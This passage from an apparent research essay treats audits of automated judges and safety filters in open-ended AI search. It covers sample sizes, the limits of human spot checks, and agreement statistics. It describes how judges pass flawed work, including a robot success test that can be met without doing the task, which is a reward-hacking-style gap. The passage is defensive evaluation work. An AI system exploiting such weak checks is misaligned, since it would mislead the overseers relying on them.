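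Sampling only the refusals saves work when the aim is to limit wrongful refusals as a share of all proposals. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* compares this with sampling everything. Suppose a filter refuses half of the proposals and the researchers want to show that it wrongly refuses no more than 1 percent of the total. They would need to find no wrongful refusals in a sample of 299 from all proposals, or in a sample of 149 from the refusals alone. The second sample can be smaller because 1 percent of all proposals is 2 percent of the refusals.

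People can't reliably recognise a stepping stone by reading it, because its value depends on what it leads to. A search could instead admit a small random share of rejected candidates to a separate archive and track their descendants. This is reasonable for tasks and stories, but not for artifacts that a safety filter rejected.

### Human checks in published systems

*Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) describes an open-ended search for things that a language model can and can't do. One model invents tasks, another attempts them, and code or a model judge scores the answers. With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 cycles produced 1,330 tasks that passed a filter for being interestingly new.

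The researchers then surveyed people online who had experience with language models. They considered 92.2 percent of the tasks clear and valid. The automatic scoring agreed with their judgments well overall, with an F1 score of 0.86, but it passed bad answers somewhat more often than it failed good ones. Agreement was lower on tasks they rated very difficult. Raters had at most two minutes per task and earned $0.25 for each. The survey cost $329.25 including fees, so it collected fewer than 1,317 ratings.

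An F1 score can be high even when a judge passes most bad answers, because it doesn't count the bad answers that the judge correctly rejects. *Goal2Story* (2025), which generates short descriptions of what software users need, reports an F1 score of 75 percent for an automatic quality check on 20 examples. Yet the check passed 70.6 percent of what people rejected. The published figures are consistent with 60 human judgments, including 17 rejections, and with the check having passed 12 of those 17.

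Fifty people checked OMNI-EPIC's success test by watching videos of the robots, spending less than a minute on each. They agreed with the test only 72.7 percent of the time. One possible reason is that the test can check too little of the task. In one published program, the robot must push a box against a wall, climb onto the box and jump on top of the wall, but the success test only checks whether the robot is touching the wall. A robot that drove around the box and bumped into the wall would pass, although a person watching the video would see that it hadn't done the task.

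Neither survey asked whether the tasks were interesting. This is a serious gap in OMNI-EPIC, because the model that counted interesting tasks accepted every task that the robots learned. Faldor and colleagues take this to mean that all of those tasks were interesting, but a judge that accepts every task would give the same result.

Instead of surveying mathematicians, Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, uses choices they had already made, such as which theorems they list as main results in a library of formal proofs. Qwen2.5-32B, a 2024 model, ranked a main result above another theorem from the same field 76 percent of the time. It did much worse at telling a notable theorem from close variants written by a model, ranking the real one first in 45 percent of groups, compared with 26 percent expected by chance. An archive search constantly produces close variants, so a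 judge's agreement with mathematicians on ordinary theorems may not carry over to such a search.

High agreement can also be less impressive than it looks. In *Lost in Delegation* (2026), a GPT-5.6 model judged whether two successive web searches were essentially the same, and it matched the majority of three human raters on 97 percent of 102 pairs. A measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

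$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. The judge's kappa of 0.65 implies a chance agreement of about 92 percent, which is this high because one answer was correct for nearly all the pairs. Similarly, in a spot check of an archive where false passes are rare, a judge that passes every item will agree with people almost every time.

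### What human raters miss

The human raters were also divided on all three disagreements in that study. When people disagree, the rule for combining their answers affects the result. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), three people each judged whether 100 questions to a chatbot were open-ended. By majority vote, 89 percent were, but all of them were if one yes was enough. A spot check should therefore fix the rule in advance. It also needs more than one rater for some artifacts. *Operationalising Multi-Dimensional Evaluation for Conversational Agents* (2026) had 12,980 human labels but only one rater per record, so it couldn't measure how far the raters agreed.

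Raters sometimes disagree about what is interesting because their tastes differ, and a majority vote would hide those differences. Gangloff found that individual mathematicians have stable preferences, though these were small compared with the preferences they share. When an archive is meant for a broad audience, recording each rater's answer separately avoids judging it by the average person's taste.

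Lack of expertise is a different problem. Lu and colleagues list as a success GPT-4o's mathematical model of a cave ecosystem, in which light from crystals feeds algae and the algae feed fish. The answer has tidy equations and a list of five equilibria, states in which nothing changes. But its equation for the crystals is

$$\frac{dx_1}{dt} = r_1 x_1 - d_1 x_1$$

where $x_1$ is the quantity of crystals, and $r_1$ and $d_1$ are their rates of growth and loss. Unless these rates happen to be equal, the crystals grow or shrink until none are left, so four of the five equilibria don't exist. A rater with two minutes and no background in mathematics would probably pass the answer for the same reason as a model judge, because it looks complete. Experts can also be taken in by appearance, as happened with the research ideas that seemed better on paper than after 100 hours of work.

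If readers notice only a share $s$ of false passes, the upper limit $U$ on the false-pass rate from a clean sample rises to $U/s$. With $s = 0.6$, 60 clean artifacts put the rate below 8.1 percent instead of 4.9 percent. Researchers can estimate $s$ by planting known false passes in the sample, but only for the kinds of error they know about. If a flattering introduction misleads every reader as well as the judge, $s$ is zero for that flaw and a larger sample won't reveal it, though more time per artifact or a rater with different expertise might.

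### After a failed check

Readers also raise false alarms. If they wrongly reject 1 percent of good artifacts, they have a 45 percent chance of rejecting at least one in a sample of 60 good ones. So when an artifact fails, the first response should be a second reading by someone who doesn't know the first verdict. Meanwhile, the search can stop breeding from that artifact.

If a spot check confirms even one dangerous artifact, that is enough reason to stop a search that relies on a safety filter. For judges of value or interest, the researchers can decide beforehand what share of false passes they will tolerate. If they tolerate 10 percent, a sample of 60 at that rate will contain about six false passes on average, and 11 or more in only 3 percent of samples, so 11 is a sensible point at which to stop and refresh the judge.

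Deleting only the false passes that readers found does little, because three in a sample of 60 suggest about 250 in a list of 5,000. The three are more useful as clues. Reading their ancestors, siblings and descendants can show whether they share a trick, which the researchers can then look for throughout the archive. If a fault in the code let the artifacts through, the researchers have to repair the code instead of the judge. After the repair, they need a new random sample of admissions to tell whether the rate of false passes has fallen, because the targeted reading that traced the fault can't estimate that rate.
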